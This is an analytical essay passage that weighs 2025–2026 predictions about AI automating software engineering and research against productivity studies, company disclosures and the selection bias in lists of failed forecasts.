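The "all" in Amodei's Davos prediction will almost certainly prove wrong unless there is a very large change in the next seven weeks. Whether "most" proves right depends on whether directing and reviewing count as part of what engineers do. Both have always been part of the job, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time on them.

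When the project is rewriting existing software, though, AI already does most of the work. In 2026 Claude, supervised by Jarred Sumner, moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the rebuild with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two. A team of five, paid $200,000 a year each for eighteen months, would have cost $1.5 million. At the same salary, the rebuild cost about $180,000 including the one engineer's pay, or somewhat more with the supporting team.

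Rewrites suit AI unusually well because an agent can run the old and new programs, compare the results and keep fixing the differences. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI was especially good at this kind of replication when he tested it on very large projects. He still spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents, and had to prompt them to continue because they tended to stop before the work was finished. A new product has no old version to compare against, so the speed of the Bun rewrite is a poor guide to how fast a founder can build one.

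On a podcast in early 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, predicted that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and everyone would code. "The title software engineer is going to start to go away," he said, and "builder" would replace it. Futurism quotes him as saying he had not edited a line of code by hand since November. He also thought people could not yet be "totally hands-off", because somebody had to make sure the code was correct and safe.

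Read narrowly, Cherny's prediction that the title would "start" to disappear could hardly be wrong, because a single company renaming its engineers would fulfill it. A fair test would compare how often programming job ads used the title at the beginning and end of 2026. Startup hiring figures show no sign that engineers are disappearing, and Anthropic's own filing still uses the word "engineers" for the people who direct Claude.

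Cherny's prediction that "everyone codes" has held up better. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people in every major occupation could get coding tasks done with Claude, though the study covered only those who had chosen to try. But Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which is some evidence against his prediction that knowing the fundamentals won't matter "in a year or two".

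Patel noticed that a correct prediction about a capability can easily give listeners the wrong idea of its effects. In 2023 Amodei told him that in three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to distinguish from one with a generally well-educated person. When they spoke again in February 2026, Patel agreed that this had come true but found it unsatisfying, because he had assumed that a system able to do that could also automate large parts of office work.

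### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the closest of these predictions to a proper forecast, because it named a month and the company published data that month. Altman said in October 2025 that "we think it is plausible" to have one by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

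Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition may also have become easier to meet. Before the deadline, a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which draws on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, described an intern that could "independently" tackle tasks of a few days. The September definition involves working under direction, which is reasonable because human interns do too, but a laboratory gains much less from an assistant that needs frequent help.

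OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded by having another AI agent classify the results of researchers' requests, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. More complex tasks needed more steering, so a task of several days would presumably need more still.

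The announcement's most quoted figure is 3.1, the number of agent-workdays OpenAI's research organization used for every human workday. This measures how long the agents ran, about 25 hours for each eight-hour human day. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person could finish in two still adds a whole workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the related point that the figure reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

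Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is less prominent but more persuasive, because researchers would not skip office hours to help the company meet a target. The agents must therefore be solving real problems, although high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what the agents produced.

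OpenAI therefore met its goal in the form it announced in September. Its goal for March 2028 is much harder. It aims to build an AI researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### Hinton's radiologists

People who doubt predictions about automated work often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, cites a count in which the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The country still has a shortage of radiologists, and researchers expect their number to grow by about another quarter by 2055.

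Hinton's advice was clearly bad, because a medical student who followed it would have avoided a profession that was short of people. The website didn't grade his separate claim about performance. It counted the forecast as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, but software could read scans better than a radiologist without changing the number of radiologists. For example, if reading scans took 40% of radiologists' time and AI did all of it, a hospital could treat the same patients with 60% of its radiologists. If cheaper readings then led doctors to order two-thirds more scans, and each scan still involved the same amount of other work, the hospital would need all of its radiologists again.

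Cheaper code could protect software engineers in the same way. But a hospital needs a licensed doctor who is legally responsible for a diagnosis, while most companies can change who writes their software whenever they like. Engineering could therefore change much faster than radiology did, once AI is good enough.

### A 19% slowdown and a fourfold gain

If AI writes so much code, engineers should be getting more done. Measurements of the change in their output range from a decrease to a fourfold increase.

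The lowest figure comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

When Patel asked Amodei about this result, Amodei replied that Anthropic had "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not". He said the company could see the gains in its model launches every few months. Patel asked why, in that case, the developer of the best coding model never kept a lasting lead, and why the world hadn't seen a flood of new software. Amodei thought the advantage had only just become large enough to notice. His answer is plausible, but commercial pressure doesn't stop people from misjudging their own speed.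 The developers in METR's trial misjudged theirs, and they had no obvious reason to fool themselves either.

The range of 1.04x to 1.2x that Kokotajlo considered comes from METR's follow-up. METR thought it was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. This can lower the estimate a lot. Suppose AI makes five developers 1.1 times as fast and five others twice as fast. With equal workloads, the ten together are 1.42 times as fast. If four of the second group refuse to take part, the measured speed-up for the remaining six is only 1.19x.

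The fourfold figure comes from a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in spring 2026. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic believes the real number is somewhat lower. It also said that the eightfold increase in code it was then reporting almost certainly overstated the true gain.

Better tools explain part of the gap. Anthropic's staff were rating models released about a year after METR's first trial, and they had access to the strongest ones before most other people. They also knew the tools very well, and their company had organized its work around them. The developers in the trial had years of experience with their own projects, so an AI had less to add.

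Misjudgement probably explains another part. Developers in METR's trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees misjudged their speed by the same factor, their 4x would really be about 2.7x, though nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as the tools improve.

People also take on different work when AI makes it faster. An engineer might once have spent five days a week on important tasks. With AI, these take four days, and the engineer spends the fifth building charts and small tools that would have taken 16 days by hand. If asked how long the week's output would have taken without AI, the engineer can truthfully answer 21 days, a gain of more than four times. But nobody would have spent 16 days on those extras. If they are worth as much as two days of the old work,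 the engineer produces only 1.4 times as much value.

A company's overall progress rises by less than its engineers' output, because some of the work doesn't speed up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

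1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If employees work four times as fast (s = 4), the overall speedup stays below 2 as long as the work they accelerated originally took less than two-thirds of the total time (f < 2/3). Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with its survey, even if employees judged their own speed accurately. Training runs, scarce computing power and decisions about what to try could easily account for the other third.

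Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was doubling engineers' speed in August 2026 seems reasonable for people at a leading AI company. It would be too high for many engineers elsewhere, especially those with old software, strict security rules or little practice with agents. A founder can get a better estimate for their own team by randomly assigning a few dozen similar tasks to be done with or without AI, although engineers may now object to working without it.

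### Speakers' interests and lists of failures

Most of the people who made these predictions stood to gain if others believed them. Amodei and Cherny work for a company that sells a coding agent. According to Infobae, AI News Today said that Anthropic's 90% figure also works as an advertisement, since Anthropic is saying that its product does nearly all of its engineering. Zuckerberg made his remark in the same month he announced that Meta would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, up from $38–40 billion the year before, and an AI that could soon do engineers' work would help to justify that spending.

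Insiders also know things the public doesn't, because they use models months before release. Amodei was right that code would be among the first kinds of work to change. Ignoring predictions from everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the people with the best information.

Statements that don't help the speaker's case deserve extra weight. Google sells coding models too, so it had little to gain by disclosing that 88% of DeepMind's code changes needed human involvement. Anthropic also had little to gain by saying in August that its research was not yet twice as fast. But a company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer to sound slow. Claims in a stock market filing deserve more trust than remarks on a podcast, because investors can sue over misleading ones. Even in its filing, though, Anthropic warns that several of its operating figures come from internal systems that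 no third party has verified.

Infobae reports that Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A company that expected to need almost no engineers within a year would probably not have grown so fast, although many of the new employees work in sales and other non-engineering departments. Amodei said in October 2025 that companies might need more engineers, because each one could achieve more with AI. He told the same audience that an engineer becomes ten times as productive when AI writes 90% of the code. Four months later he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%.

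Lists of past predictions are biased because people tend to remember extreme predictions, and extreme predictions with short deadlines fail more often. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as a success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Amodei's 90% prediction and Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The site collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, so its 20% success rate is not a reliable estimate for AI forecasts in general.

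Suppose that half of 100 predictions come true, and that a list includes 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. The list will contain 40 failures and 10 successes, a success rate of 20% rather than 50%. Five cases are also far too few to measure a success rate. Even if the site had chosen them at random, one success in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

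Such lists also tend to leave out people who underestimated AI, like the experts who thought a Millennium Prize problem would probably remain unsolved through the 2020s, and people whose predictions were too moderate to attract attention. In the spring of 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. His prediction isn't among the 11 on the site, but for the industry as a whole it may turn out to be much more accurate than Amodei's forecast of six months.
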